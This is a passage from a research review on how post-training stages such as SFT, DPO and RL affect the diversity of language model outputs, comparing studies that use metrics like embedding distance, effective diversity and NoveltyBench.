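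EAD more than tripled while the embedding distance fell by almost two thirds, so the assistants used a wider range of phrases to write more similar stories. Part of the rise in EAD may reflect less repetition within each story. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) note in *Mind the Gap* that base models asked for a story often produce degenerate, repetitive text. EAD pools the words of all 16 outputs, so repetition within each story lowers the score even if the stories differ from one another.

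Scores from the inference classifier, which detects contradictions, changed much less. They were 1.16 for the base model, 1.12 for Think and 1.02 for Instruct. Think's stories therefore contradicted each other about what happened nearly as often as the base model's did, even though an encoder placed them close together. A reader who cares about plot might find Think's stories more varied than their embedding distance implies, but the classifier is only a rough guide to the plots of long texts.

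### Switching off the reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether Think's answers were less varied because it reasons before answering. They began each response with an empty reasoning section, so that the model had to answer immediately. They report that this did not restore variety, and conclude that the collapse is in the model's weights, not in the format of its output.

Their figures support this more strongly for some tasks than for others. On GSM8K, the embedding distance barely changed, from 0.051 to 0.052, while accuracy fell by 18 points. On the programming test HumanEval, variety fell from 0.117 to 0.060. For stories, it rose from 0.199 to 0.245, recovering about an eighth of what post-training had removed. The judge still preferred these stories to the base model's 93% of the time. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that reasoning may impose a template on a story.

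Summaries are a clear exception. On TL;DR, a set of forum posts to summarise, variety doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, but the judge preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries only 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2%. On CNN/DailyMail, variety more than doubled and the model's win rate against the references fell from 97.8% to 49.6%. Much of the added variety probably came from poor summarising. Think was also never trained to answer without reasoning, so it may behave differently here from a model trained to answer directly.

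### Training only to follow instructions

RL-Zero-IF, one of the six RL-Zero models, was rewarded for following instructions and had no example answers or preference pairs to imitate. If learning to follow instructions were what reduces variety, this training should have reduced it.

Karouzos and colleagues report that RL-Zero-IF kept 99% of the base model's variety on average. The table compares this model with the base model and the two finished assistants. The IFEval score is the share of first attempts that met the conditions under the strict check.

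| Model | IFEval score | Passed at least once in 16 tries | Variety on IFEval | Variety on stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 44.7% | 74.1% | 0.349 | 0.540 |
| RL-Zero-IF | 59.7% | 75.0% | 0.397 | 0.546 |
| Think | 78.7% | 91.7% | 0.196 | 0.199 |
| Instruct | 82.1% | 89.3% | 0.154 | 0.202 |

Compliance rose by 15 points, and variety on the same prompts rose too. Variety also rose among the compliant answers alone, so failures cannot explain the whole increase. This is strong evidence against the claim that any gain in compliance must reduce variety among answers to the same instruction. It also fits the theory, in which a pass-or-fail reward gives every compliant answer the same score.

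Compliance improved only partly. Karouzos and colleagues report an IFEval score of 49% for the RL-Zero models and 79% for Think. The 49% figure matches the average of all six RL-Zero models, five of which were trained on other rewards. RL-Zero-IF scored above that average but closed only about 44% of the gap between the base model and Think. Nobody knows whether closing the rest of the gap with the same training would have reduced variety.

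RL-Zero-IF also learned to follow almost no prompts that the base model could not. The share of prompts it passed at least once in 16 tries rose by less than a percentage point, so RL mainly made the model more reliable on prompts it could already follow sometimes. For the SFT models, that share rose by 15 points or more. A model may need examples to learn how to meet harder conditions, and learning from narrow examples may also narrow its output. The data are consistent with this explanation but do not test it.

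The average of 99% also depends heavily on one task. On CRUXEval, a test of predicting what code will do, the model's variety doubled. Without that task, the average calculated from the published figures is about 93%. On Alpaca, variety fell from 0.319 to 0.176, nearly as low as in the assistants, and the judge preferred the base model's answers about two thirds of the time. The IFEval result also depends on the measure, since the inference classifier's score fell from 1.05 to 0.89 while the embedding distance rose. For stories, variety did not fall, but quality hardly changed, presumably because the reward did not measure writing quality. The judge preferred RL-Zero-IF's stories to the base model's 52% of the time.

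The loss of variety depended on the type of reward. On average, the RL-Zero model trained on code kept 88% of the base model's variety, the one trained on instructions kept more, and models trained on mathematics fell in between. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the more narrowly the reward defines success, the more variety the model loses. Tests for code rule out many programs, while a great many texts can meet an instruction to avoid commas or write more than 300 words.

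An RL-Zero model trained on code for more steps gives some evidence on whether RL-Zero models stay varied only because they train too briefly to change much. Its success rate on HumanEval was 66.5%, compared with 2.7% for the shorter run, and the variety of its programs was 0.439, still above the base model's 0.411. However, its working programs were less varied than the shorter run's working programs, so the overall figure partly reflects the many ways a program can fail.

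### Studies that find the largest loss at DPO

Peeperkorn and colleagues studied two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models from 2024 and concluded that DPO reduced variety the most. They used 53 story ideas, each with 50 human-written stories, and had every version of the models write 50 stories per idea. Per-idea measures such as the Vendi score declined with each stage. Two other measures, recall and MAUVE, fell most sharply at DPO. The final RL stage had little effect.

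Peeperkorn and colleagues embed every story and draw a sphere around each of the model's stories, large enough to reach its third-nearest neighbour. Recall is the share of human stories that lie inside at least one sphere. They pool the stories for all 53 ideas before calculating recall, so it does not measure how much repeated answers to one idea differ. Recall also depends on where the model's stories lie, as well as how far apart they are. A model that switched to an unusual style would lose recall even if its stories varied as widely as before. Preference training may well change style in that way, so a sharp fall in recall at DPO doesn't necessarily mean that repeated stories became much more alike at that stage.

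Base models often failed to write a story, so Peeperkorn and colleagues started each of the 50 stories for an idea with the first 20 tokens of a different human story. This made the comparison fairer, but it gave all the models some variety that they had not produced themselves.

The result can depend on the measure, even for the same texts. Li and colleagues gave their four versions of OLMo 32B the first 40% to 90% of stories written by people, then compared the continuations using an encoder that responds to style, not content. The table shows the variance in style across continuations of different *New Yorker* stories, relative to human writing, and across five continuations of the same opening, relative to the base model.

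| Version | Across stories (human = 1) | Same opening (base = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.03 | 1 |
| After SFT | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| After DPO and after RL | about 0.5 | 0.37 to 0.43 |

SFT removed 86% of the base model's variance on the across-story measure, but only 17% on the same-opening measure, a form of within-instruction variety calculated from the same continuations. Most of the loss on the same-opening measure came at DPO. SFT seems to have given the model a similar voice for every story, while repeated attempts at one story still varied in style. DPO then made those attempts more alike.

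Across different stories, the base model's style varied six times as much as the human authors' style. SFT brought the variation close to the human level, and only DPO took it far below. If human fiction is the standard, some of the variety lost during SFT was excess, but SFT also moved the model's style further from the human authors' style.

Emotion changed in a similar way. Li and colleagues' classifier detected conflict in about 47% of the base model's sentences, 20% of the human authors' and 7.5% of the final model's. The share of neutral sentences rose from 13% in the base model to 45% in the final one, compared with 29% in the human stories. Post-training overshot the human level on both measures.

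Li and colleagues also compared continuations of stories from the *New Yorker*, a public website and a set of writing workshops. On a measure of the distance between styles, the human texts from these sources were up to 0.61 apart, but the final model's continuations were at most 0.01 apart. So training that makes a model respond more to instructions can also make its style depend less on the text it is continuing. The instruction was always the same, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model would have kept to the magazine's style if asked.

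Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, also traces the loss to DPO. Liu sampled ten answers to each of a set of factual questions and measured how often all ten fell into a single group of similar answers. For Zephyr, an assistant built on Mistral 7B, the rate was 0% in the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. Average entropy per token also fell more than twice as much during DPO as during SFT. DPO does not reduce variety equally in every model, however. In Tülu 3, whose developers used a different training recipe, the rate was only 0.5% after all of post-training.

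### Whether base models already have favourites

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue instead that the sameness begins in pretraining, which gives a model its preferred answers, and that SFT only reveals or strengthens them. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from four models, at three stages of training. The distances below are one minus the similarities they report.

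| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.210 | 0.178 | 0.169 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.188 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.294 | 0.198 | 0.193 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.268 | 0.181 | 0.185 |

Fortier and colleagues emphasise that answers were already very similar after SFT and describe the later changes as modest. For Tülu 3.1 8B, average similarity rose only from 0.706 to 0.802 at DPO, but if variety is measured as one minus similarity, DPO removed about a third of what was left after SFT. The requests were already known to produce similar answers. The comparison also left out the base models because they need special prompts to answer at all, so it shows that much of the sameness precedes DPO, but not how much of it SFT caused.

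To look for the cause of reduced variety, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. They then had it write 100 metaphors for each of five topics that the training metaphors didn't cover: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. On average, the most common image for a topic, such as a river for time, appeared in 39% of the metaphors, although none of the training metaphors had used it.

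Fortier and colleagues then added one training metaphor for each topic. When that metaphor was the model's existing favourite, the favourite's average share rose to 69%. When it was an implausible food image, such as time as a sandwich, the model never adopted it, and the favourite's share fell only to 32%. They conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence behind it. The model did learn the sandwich metaphor when the same metaphor appeared five to seven times in the training data. A full SFT dataset can have millions of examples, so any habit shared by the models that wrote them will appear far more than seven times. The experiment shows that a single example does little to change an established preference, but a habit repeated throughout the data could still shape the model.

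Their tests of base models are more persuasive. When Llama 3.1 8B only had to complete the sentence "time is", its images ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When the prompt opened like an assistant's reply, with "Sure! Happy to help.", 87% of its metaphors for time used a river. OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B used a thief in 85% and 76% of cases. These models had no further training, so they already had a dominant image that the right prompt could bring out. For some topics the leading image was much less common, with a share of only 16% for nostalgia in Qwen3.

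The examples in a prompt also changed how varied the metaphors were. When the prompt gave three common metaphors, 99% of the new metaphors for time used a river or a thief. When it gave three less conventional ones, 71% used one of 26 other images. The variety of a base model's output therefore depends on the prompt's clues about what kind of text the model is continuing, so there is no single level of variety for later training to reduce.

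This suggests one way a base model can be varied and still have narrow favourites. It has learned from the writing of many people, and some of its variety comes from uncertainty about which of them to imitate when given a bare prompt. An assistant's greeting removes much of that uncertainty, and post-training may remove it permanently. The model would then write with less variety but still be able to write other things. However, the base model's favourites do not fully determine the assistant's. Fortier and colleagues found that the leading image for a topic sometimes changed between the base model, their own fine-tuned version and Meta's official assistant.

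### Fine-tuning that restores variety

If SFT copies its examples, varied examples should produce a varied model. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this with data from large numbers of people. They measure variety by the probability that two independent answers to one prompt are the same:

C(p) = Σ p(a)², summed over all possible answers a

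If four answers are equally likely, C is 0.25. If one answer has a probability of 70% and the other three have 10% each, C is 0.52. The ratio R is the model's C divided by the C of the people it should imitate. If R is 1, the model is as varied as the people. If R is above 1, the model is too narrow, and if R is below 1, it is too varied.

The theory shows that SFT on a limited number of examples can miss in either direction. Let b(a) be the difference between the model's average probability for an answer, over many repeated training runs, and its true probability. Then

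average R = 1 + [variance between runs + Σ b(a)² + 2 × Σ p(a) b(a)] / C(p)

The variance and the squared differences can only raise R. Suppose people choose equally between two endings, and each run trains on one example until the model copies it every time. Over many runs, the models match people's choices on average, but each model gives only one ending, so R is 2. The last term can lower R. If people choose one ending 90% of the time and the model gives both equally often, the model is too varied and R is about 0.61.

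Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two values of C can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A model that fits the human distribution closely enough must therefore have nearly the right variety. The guarantee is much weaker for long texts, because the divergence adds up over tokens. An average of 0.01 per token comes to 1 over 100 tokens, which limits the gap to at most 1, and that is already true because C always lies between 0 and 1.

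The experiments support the theory for short answers. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small assistants from the Gemma and Qwen families on answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models began with a median R between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, began near the human level. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all four came within 10% of the human level on every survey. Training on fewer examples could move a model further from the human level. On one survey, a small training set raised Qwen3.5-2B's R to 2.22 before more data lowered it again.

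On programming problems, the four models' ratios to the human level ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 before fine-tuning, which moved all of them closer to 1. SFT therefore increased variety in the models that were too narrow and reduced it in those that were too varied, which rules out the idea that it always narrows a model. However, choosing a survey answer is very different from writing a story, and the experiments did not test whether the models still followed other instructions as well.

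### How far the studies disagree

Differences in training data explain much of the disagreement about SFT. Think was trained on the output of two related models and became narrow, while the survey models were trained on data from thousands of people and matched their variety. Fortier and colleagues doubt that more diverse examples would solve the problem, but their evidence comes from adding a few metaphors to about a thousand examples. The survey results suggest that the amount of varied data matters, since the smallest training sets also failed to help in that study. Karouzos and colleagues found that Think and Instruct ended with similar variety despite their different SFT data. Varied SFT examples may therefore help little if DPO later removes the variety they preserved.

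Much of the conflict over DPO comes from differences between measures. Embedding distance between repeated answers, coverage of human stories and variance in style across stories can each point to a different stage. Liu counts only complete collapses, which leaves out any loss where at least one answer still falls in a second group. This helps explain why Tülu 3 showed almost no collapse in Liu's test, while a closely related version lost a third of its remaining variety at DPO in Fortier and colleagues' test. The questions also differed, with one test using factual questions and the other open-ended requests.

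The prompt mainly affects how much of the loss researchers attribute to SFT. Li and colleagues gave the base model only the opening of a story, but gave the later versions an instruction in a chat format. They warn that comparing the base and SFT models therefore combines the effect of training with that of the prompt. Peeperkorn and colleagues found that the same finished assistants generally wrote less varied stories when responding to a chat message than when continuing a plain text. Some of the loss that researchers attribute to SFT therefore appears only in the chat format. This makes no difference to most users, because they use only that format.

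Sampling settings seem to matter least. Karouzos and colleagues generated all their outputs at a temperature of 0.6, while Fortier and colleagues and Peeperkorn and colleagues used 1.0. Karouzos and colleagues found that the base model's embedding distance was 11% lower on average at 0.6 than at its recommended settings, a much smaller reduction than the 62% drop in Think at SFT. They did not repeat the check for the later versions, where the effect might differ. In the metaphor experiment, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 lowered the favourite image's average share from 39% to 28%, but the favourite stayed the same for all five topics.

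No study has varied the data and the training method separately. A direct test would be to fine-tune copies of one base model on answers to the same requests, using answers from two teachers for some copies and from many teachers for others, and then give every copy the same DPO and RL. Measuring compliance and variety after each stage would show whether the fine-tuning examples determine which stage reduces variety, and whether a model that starts DPO with more variety keeps any of the extra variety.

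## Do better models still vary less once poor answers are set aside?

On most tasks where researchers have compared only the good answers, those from post-trained models vary less than those from their base models. But post-trained models give many more good answers, so a fixed number of answers drawn from one may still include more distinct good ones.

Any figure for lost variety is open to the objection that some of the base model's variety consists of mistakes. Pairwise measures magnify this problem because one failure is enough to affect a pair. Olmo 3's base model meets IFEval's conditions in about 45% of its answers. If its failures were spread evenly across the prompts, only about 20% of the pairs behind its variety score would consist of two compliant answers. Training that only removed failures would therefore change the other 80%. How far the score fell would depend on whether the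 failures differed from other answers more than the compliant answers differed from one another.

### Counting different answers that are usable

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, build the objection into their measure. They call it effective semantic diversity, and in its simplest form it is

effective diversity = number of different valid outputs / number of outputs drawn

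Suppose a base model and an assistant each write 32 programs, and each is scored on the number of different things its working programs do, divided by 32. Six of the base model's programs work and all six do different things, so it scores 6/32, or 0.19. The assistant writes 28 working programs that do only ten different things, so it scores 10/32, or 0.31. The assistant scores higher even though it repeats itself far more.

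To test real models, they wrote 108 programming tasks that describe a program's input but not what the program should do with it. The programs can be scored by running them, without a judge. A program is valid if it runs without error and returns something for every test input. Two programs count as the same if they return identical outputs for all of those inputs, even if their code differs.

Stories do need one. For 100 prompts from WritingPrompts, GPT-4.1 mini rated the quality V of each story and the similarity Sim of pairs of stories, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance between stories a and b is then

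d(a, b) = V(a) × V(b) × (1 − Sim(a, b))

Two polished stories with a quality of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8 get a distance score of 0.16. Two rough drafts with a quality of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.4 get 0.05. The polished pair scores three times as high, even though the drafts differ from each other three times as much.

Shypula and colleagues compared versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including the Tülu models built on them. The table gives each change in standard deviations (Cohen's d), where anything beyond 0.8 counts as large. The unweighted columns ignore quality.

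| Change | Programs, unweighted | Programs, effective | Stories, unweighted | Stories, effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base to any post-trained model | −1.53 | +1.34 | −3.60 | +1.50 |
| SFT to DPO | −1.52 | +0.39 | −1.61 | +0.96 |
| SFT to RL | −2.29 | +2.49 | −4.67 | +2.76 |

Every change reverses direction once quality counts. Only the gain from SFT to DPO on programs is too small to distinguish from chance.

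When Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, models trained on preferences produced more duplicates than models that had only had SFT. The reversal occurred because the preference-trained models produced so many more valid programs that the total number of different ones still rose.

The better choice of model therefore depends on how much trouble failures cause. A person who reads every draft wants the model with the higher effective diversity. Someone who can test programs automatically might do better with a less reliable model and more draws. In the same study, small models, down to about 500 million parameters, often produced the most unique programs per parameter. That result covers only 32 draws per task, and a small model might run out of new programs sooner than a large one.

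The paper also defines a pairwise version of the score for programs, but the formula as printed counts a working program and a broken one as a different pair. A model that wrote the same working program in half of its 32 draws and failed in the rest would therefore score 0.52, while a model that wrote the same program every time would score 0.

The story formula avoids this, but it multiplies two quality ratings. Doubling the quality of every story therefore quadruples the score, which is enough to offset a 75% drop in the difference between stories. Whether post-trained models score higher on stories thus depends heavily on how the judge spaces its ratings, and a stricter or more lenient scale could change the result.

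Judges may also rate unusual writing less accurately. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 people rate each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Scores from reward models and language-model judges correlated less well with the average human rating among answers that people thought about equally good, and among answers on which people disagreed. The first result is partly statistical, since correlations tend to weaken when the answers cover a narrow range of quality. But a quality gate for stories has to work on answers of similar quality, and a judge that consistently preferred one of several equally good endings would make a varied model look worse than it is.

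### How much of the loss remains among correct answers

Karouzos and colleagues separate the two effects instead of combining them. On six tasks with checkable answers, the share of the loss in embedding distance that failures cannot explain is

share remaining = fall in distance among correct outputs / fall in distance among all outputs

The paper reports that 83.4% of the loss remains on IFEval, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on the programming test MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval. The table shows the distances for the base model and the finished Instruct model.

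| Task | Base, all | Base, correct | Instruct, all | Instruct, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 |

These averages give somewhat different shares. For IFEval, the formula gives 91% for Instruct and 95% for Think. For MBPP, it gives 62% and 65% rather than 38%, which would make most of that loss real narrowing. For HumanEval, it gives about 10% for Instruct. The tasks rank in the same order either way, but the MBPP figure is too uncertain to support an argument.

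The gap between IFEval and HumanEval makes sense given how models fail on each. An answer that uses a comma where commas are forbidden is otherwise much like a compliant one, so excluding it hardly changes the average distance. A base model that fails to write a program may write almost anything, so excluding those failures removes most of the variety. The base model also solved only 14% of the HumanEval problems in 16 attempts, so its figure for correct programs comes from a small set of problems, probably the easiest.

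The objection mostly fails on IFEval, the task closest to this subject. The finished assistants' compliant answers are about half as far apart as the base model's. By Vendi score, the base model's compliant answers to a prompt amount to 3.2 different ones, compared with 2.1 to 2.3 for the post-trained models. The score tends to rise with the number of texts, and the post-trained models had nearly twice as many compliant answers, so comparing equal numbers would probably show a wider gap.

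IFEval checks only the stated conditions, so if the instruction is to avoid commas, a rambling answer without them passes. Some of the variety among the base model's compliant answers may therefore still come from poor writing, and removing it would require a second filter for quality.

Embeddings are also a crude measure of how programs differ. Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of correct programs too, using the share of code fragments that two programs do not have in common. On HumanEval, this distance was 0.59 for the base model, 0.53 for Think and 0.59 for Instruct, so there was little loss of variety to explain. On MBPP, it fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think and 0.69 for Instruct.

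The narrowing has practical drawbacks even when each answer is more likely to be right. On GSM8K, majority voting, which keeps the most common of 16 answers, raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4. Think was already right 93% of the time, so it had little room to improve, but its errors also tended to repeat. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, voting lowered the accuracy of most models, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

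### Several answers folded into one

A model's answers could also be similar because each one includes content that was previously spread across several. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that this explains much of the apparent loss of variety. Distributional pluralism means giving different views on different draws, and Overton pluralism means covering the range of reasonable views in a single answer.

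They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B (2023) on 434 contested questions and 50 open-ended requests for advice or information. Each model answered every prompt five times. On the contested questions, the overlap in vocabulary between answers rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model. Average length rose from 37 words to 412, and GPT-4's rating of helpfulness rose from 2.21 to 4.78 out of 5.

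Lake and colleagues checked whether the chat model had lost useful material. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and how fully a chat answer covered it. Base answers that contained something new were mostly unhelpful, and helpful ones mostly repeated what the chat answer covered. Positions on contested questions followed the same pattern. Most base answers said yes or no, while the chat model usually presented both sides.

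This is good evidence that a fall in variety between answers can come with a gain within each answer, but weaker evidence that nothing of value was lost. A 412-word answer will cover the content of most 37-word answers, and helpfulness was judged by GPT-4, which had been through similar training. If GPT-4 favored the same content as the chat model, it would tend to rate whatever the chat model left out as less helpful.

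*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a survey experiment, suggests that language models' answers can each cover more themes than people's and still be more alike. It compared answers by people and by models to a question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The models' answers covered a median of four themes and the human answers covered one, but the average similarity between answers was 0.535 for models and 0.347 for people. People also asked for their data to be deleted more often, in 29.6% of cases compared with 11.1% for models. Someone who read many of the models' answers would therefore get the wrong idea of how often people raise each point.

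Combining several answers into one response also does little to preserve variety in fiction. An answer to a contested question can include both yes and no, but Cindy's fence cannot both keep the groundhogs out and let them in. If a model always chooses the good harvest, its stories leave out the other endings. The argument by Lake and colleagues therefore applies much more to advice and explanation than to story endings.

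### Larger models often repeat themselves more

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 finished assistants from 2024 and early 2025 with one another, whereas the comparisons so far have been between a base model and its descendants. It used 1,100 prompts that should draw different answers from different people, such as requests for a riddle or a car recommendation, and 1,000 of them came from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each model answered every prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.

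The benchmark treats two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would gain from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different names therefore count as one. A classifier trained on 1,000 labelled pairs makes the decision and sorts the ten answers into groups, and the number of groups is the first score. The second, called utility, also counts quality:

utility = [(1 − p) / (1 − p^k)] × Σ p^(i−1) × uᵢ, summed over those answers i that differ from all earlier ones

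Here uᵢ is the quality of answer i from 1 to 10, k is the number of answers, and p is the chance that the user asks for another. With p set at 0.8 and ten answers, the first answer has a weight of 0.22 and the tenth 0.03. A model would score 10 for ten different perfect answers and 2.24 for the same perfect answer given ten times.

| Model | Utility | Different answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.63 | 5.66 |
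| Gemma 2 9B | 3.93 | 3.25 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.77 | 3.03 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.81 | 6.74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.24 | 5.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.76 | 5.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.87 | 2.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.39 | 3.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.11 | 2.65 |
| GPT-4o | 3.27 | 2.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.17 | 2.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.64 | 2.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2.50 | 1.94 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.36 | 1.76 |

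Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models in a family often give less varied answers. Gemma 2 fits this pattern well, and so do the Claude and Gemini pairs. But GPT-4o gave more distinct answers than its smaller version, and Llama 3.1 405B gave more than Llama 3.3 70B.

Counting quality weakens the pattern further among the Llama models. Llama 3.2 1B gave more distinct answers than any other model, but so many were poor that it had the lowest utility of the Llama models. The 8B model had the highest, followed by the 405B model. However, Gemma 2 2B still clearly outperformed the larger Gemma 2 models after quality was counted, as Gemini 2.0 Flash did Gemini 2.0 Pro. The larger open models were better for a user who wants a single answer, but did worse relative to the smaller ones as the assumed user became more willing to keep asking.

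Shypula and colleagues got the opposite result for model size. In their story test, larger models had slightly lower unweighted variety than smaller ones but higher effective diversity, by about half a standard deviation. The two studies used different prompts and weighted novelty and quality differently. NoveltyBench gives a repeated answer no credit, however good it is, while the story formula gives a lot of credit for polish. The effects are so small that the choice of formula can determine whether larger or smaller models score higher.

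The counts are also approximate. The paper reports the classifier's accuracy as 79% in the main text and 71% in the appendix. The classifier compares each new answer with just one member of each existing group. If it mistook incoherent text for new ideas, it would inflate the smallest models' counts.

For a human comparison, eight of the paper's authors answered the 100 prompts the team had written itself. Their answers as a group varied more than those of most of the models. Asked for the best car to buy in 2023, they named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers printed in the paper. The paper treats the human score as a rough lower bound on human variety because the eight all worked or studied at one institution. The score could also be too high, since they knew what the benchmark was for.

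It is also a comparison between one model and eight people. Zhang and colleagues point out that a single person asked eight times would probably name the same car each time. A model that repeats a few answers may also still be able to produce others. When three of the models could see their earlier answers and had to give a different one, they roughly matched the human group in variety.

### Different models, similar answers

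Different models often give similar answers, so a user may gain little variety by switching between them. Jiang and colleagues tested this with 100 open-ended requests, drawn from about 26,000 collected from real conversations. They took 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by companies in different countries, reached 0.81. Two Qwen models once produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

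The study offers little to compare these high similarities with. Answers to randomly chosen requests had a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues say this is not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that without human answers to the same requests, nobody can tell whether the similarity comes from the models or from the requests. People asked to complete "as busy as a" would often give identical answers too. The critics tried to collect human answers to three requests, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

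The critics raise a similar problem about another statistic. For each request, Jiang and colleagues picked out the 50 most similar answers and found that they came from about eight different models on average. If the models had nothing in common, all 50 might come from one. The critics ask what the number would be for 25 truly varied writers. It is easier to calculate the opposite extreme, where all 25 models are interchangeable and the 50 answers would come from about 22 of them. Eight is far below 22, so although the models shared many ideas, each still had recognisable habits.

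*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) supplies the missing human baseline. Across 13 languages, the average similarity was 0.857 among one model's answers and 0.657 among different people's answers to the same prompts. The paper deliberately compares one model with many people because one model may serve them all. Comparing different models with different people is a fairer test of the models as a group. The models' answers were still more alike than the people's in 12 of the 13 languages, but the gap shrank from 0.200 to 0.093, so more than half of the first gap comes from comparing a single source with many.

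*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports a result in the same direction from separate research. Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers on standard creativity tests were more alike than people's, even after they allowed for differences in the answers' structure.

### Stories by models and by people

Most of those answers were short, and some of the prompts had only a few sensible replies. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* compares whole stories and uses newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from late 2025 and early 2026. The human stories come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post story ideas and others write stories in reply. The study used 44 ideas with two human stories each, all 200 to 300 words long with at least 100 upvotes. The two stories for each idea were posted within 15 minutes of each other, so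 neither writer was likely to have copied the other. Ten models then wrote two stories for each idea.

The study measures similarity by presenting a reference story and two candidates for the same idea, and asking which candidate has the closer narrative. This is easier than rating similarity on a scale, and two human annotators agreed on 86 of 100 such comparisons. For the full set of 53,240, the researchers had GPT-5 break each story down into its theme, actions and outcome, and then compared embeddings of those parts. The results agreed with the human annotators 82% of the time.

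When the reference and one candidate came from the same model, that candidate was closer to the reference than the other candidate 80% to 90% of the time for most of the models. The lowest rate was 62.6%, for the SFT version of Olmo 3 7B, and the lowest among the larger models was 73.9%, for Kimi K2.5. When the reference and one candidate were both by people, the human candidate was closer only 30.8% of the time, so a person's story was usually closer to a model's than to another person's.

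This is what one would expect if models write near the middle of the human range. If each story is a point and the human stories are scattered around a centre, the average squared distance between two human stories is twice the average squared distance from a human story to the centre. A model that always wrote the central story would therefore produce something closer to most people's stories than those stories are to one another.

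It also means that the figures of 30.8% and 80% to 90% depend on the competing stories, so they are not amounts of variety. In a second test, GPT-5 compared the stories directly and the researchers kept only its most confident judgments. The same human stories then won 6.8% of the time against the four largest models, 21.6% against mid-sized open models and 50.0% against the Olmo 3 7B versions. The win rate rose because the smaller models wrote stories that were unlike human ones and so competed poorly, not because the human stories had become more alike. The researchers conclude that models converge on a generic narrative as they grow and receive more post-training. Their direct similarity scores point the same way, with pairs of human stories consistently less alike than pairs from one model.

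Errors are an unlikely explanation here. The human stories had passed a popularity filter, and the large models write competent short fiction, so neither set contains much bad text that could inflate the scores. The researchers excluded the one base model they tried because it could not write coherent stories within the word limit.

It is harder to judge how much answers vary for models from the second half of 2026. *AlienBench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.7 and others for structural novelty, which is different from variety because a model can give the same novel answer every time. Most NoveltyBench scores are for models from early 2025 or before. No study appears to have published variety scores for the newest models with a human baseline.

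### Size, capability and compliance rise together

Even the clearest of these patterns cannot show that following instructions reduces variety. Gemma 2 27B gave fewer different answers than Gemma 2 2B, but it also has more than ten times as many parameters and scores far higher on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) lists their scores as 57% and 16%. The larger model probably follows instructions better too, though NoveltyBench did not measure that. Any of these differences could explain the drop in variety, as could an unrelated difference in training. Comparing models from different companies adds differences in data, in the preferences of the people who rank answers, and in default style.

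Comparing versions of one base model removes the difference in size, but not other differences, such as training. Shypula and colleagues found that models trained on preferences wrote better and repeated themselves more than those trained only with SFT. The preference training could have produced both changes without either one causing the other.

A more informative test is to compare how much two equally accurate models vary. Karouzos and colleagues provide one such pair, RL-Zero-Math and Think, both trained from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. On MATH-Algebra, a set of algebra problems, RL-Zero-Math and Think with its reasoning switched off were each right about 49% of the time. RL-Zero-Math's correct answers were about twice as far apart as Think's (0.119 compared with 0.055), and majority voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. The two models therefore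 varied by very different amounts despite similar accuracy, although Think was working in a mode it had not been trained for.

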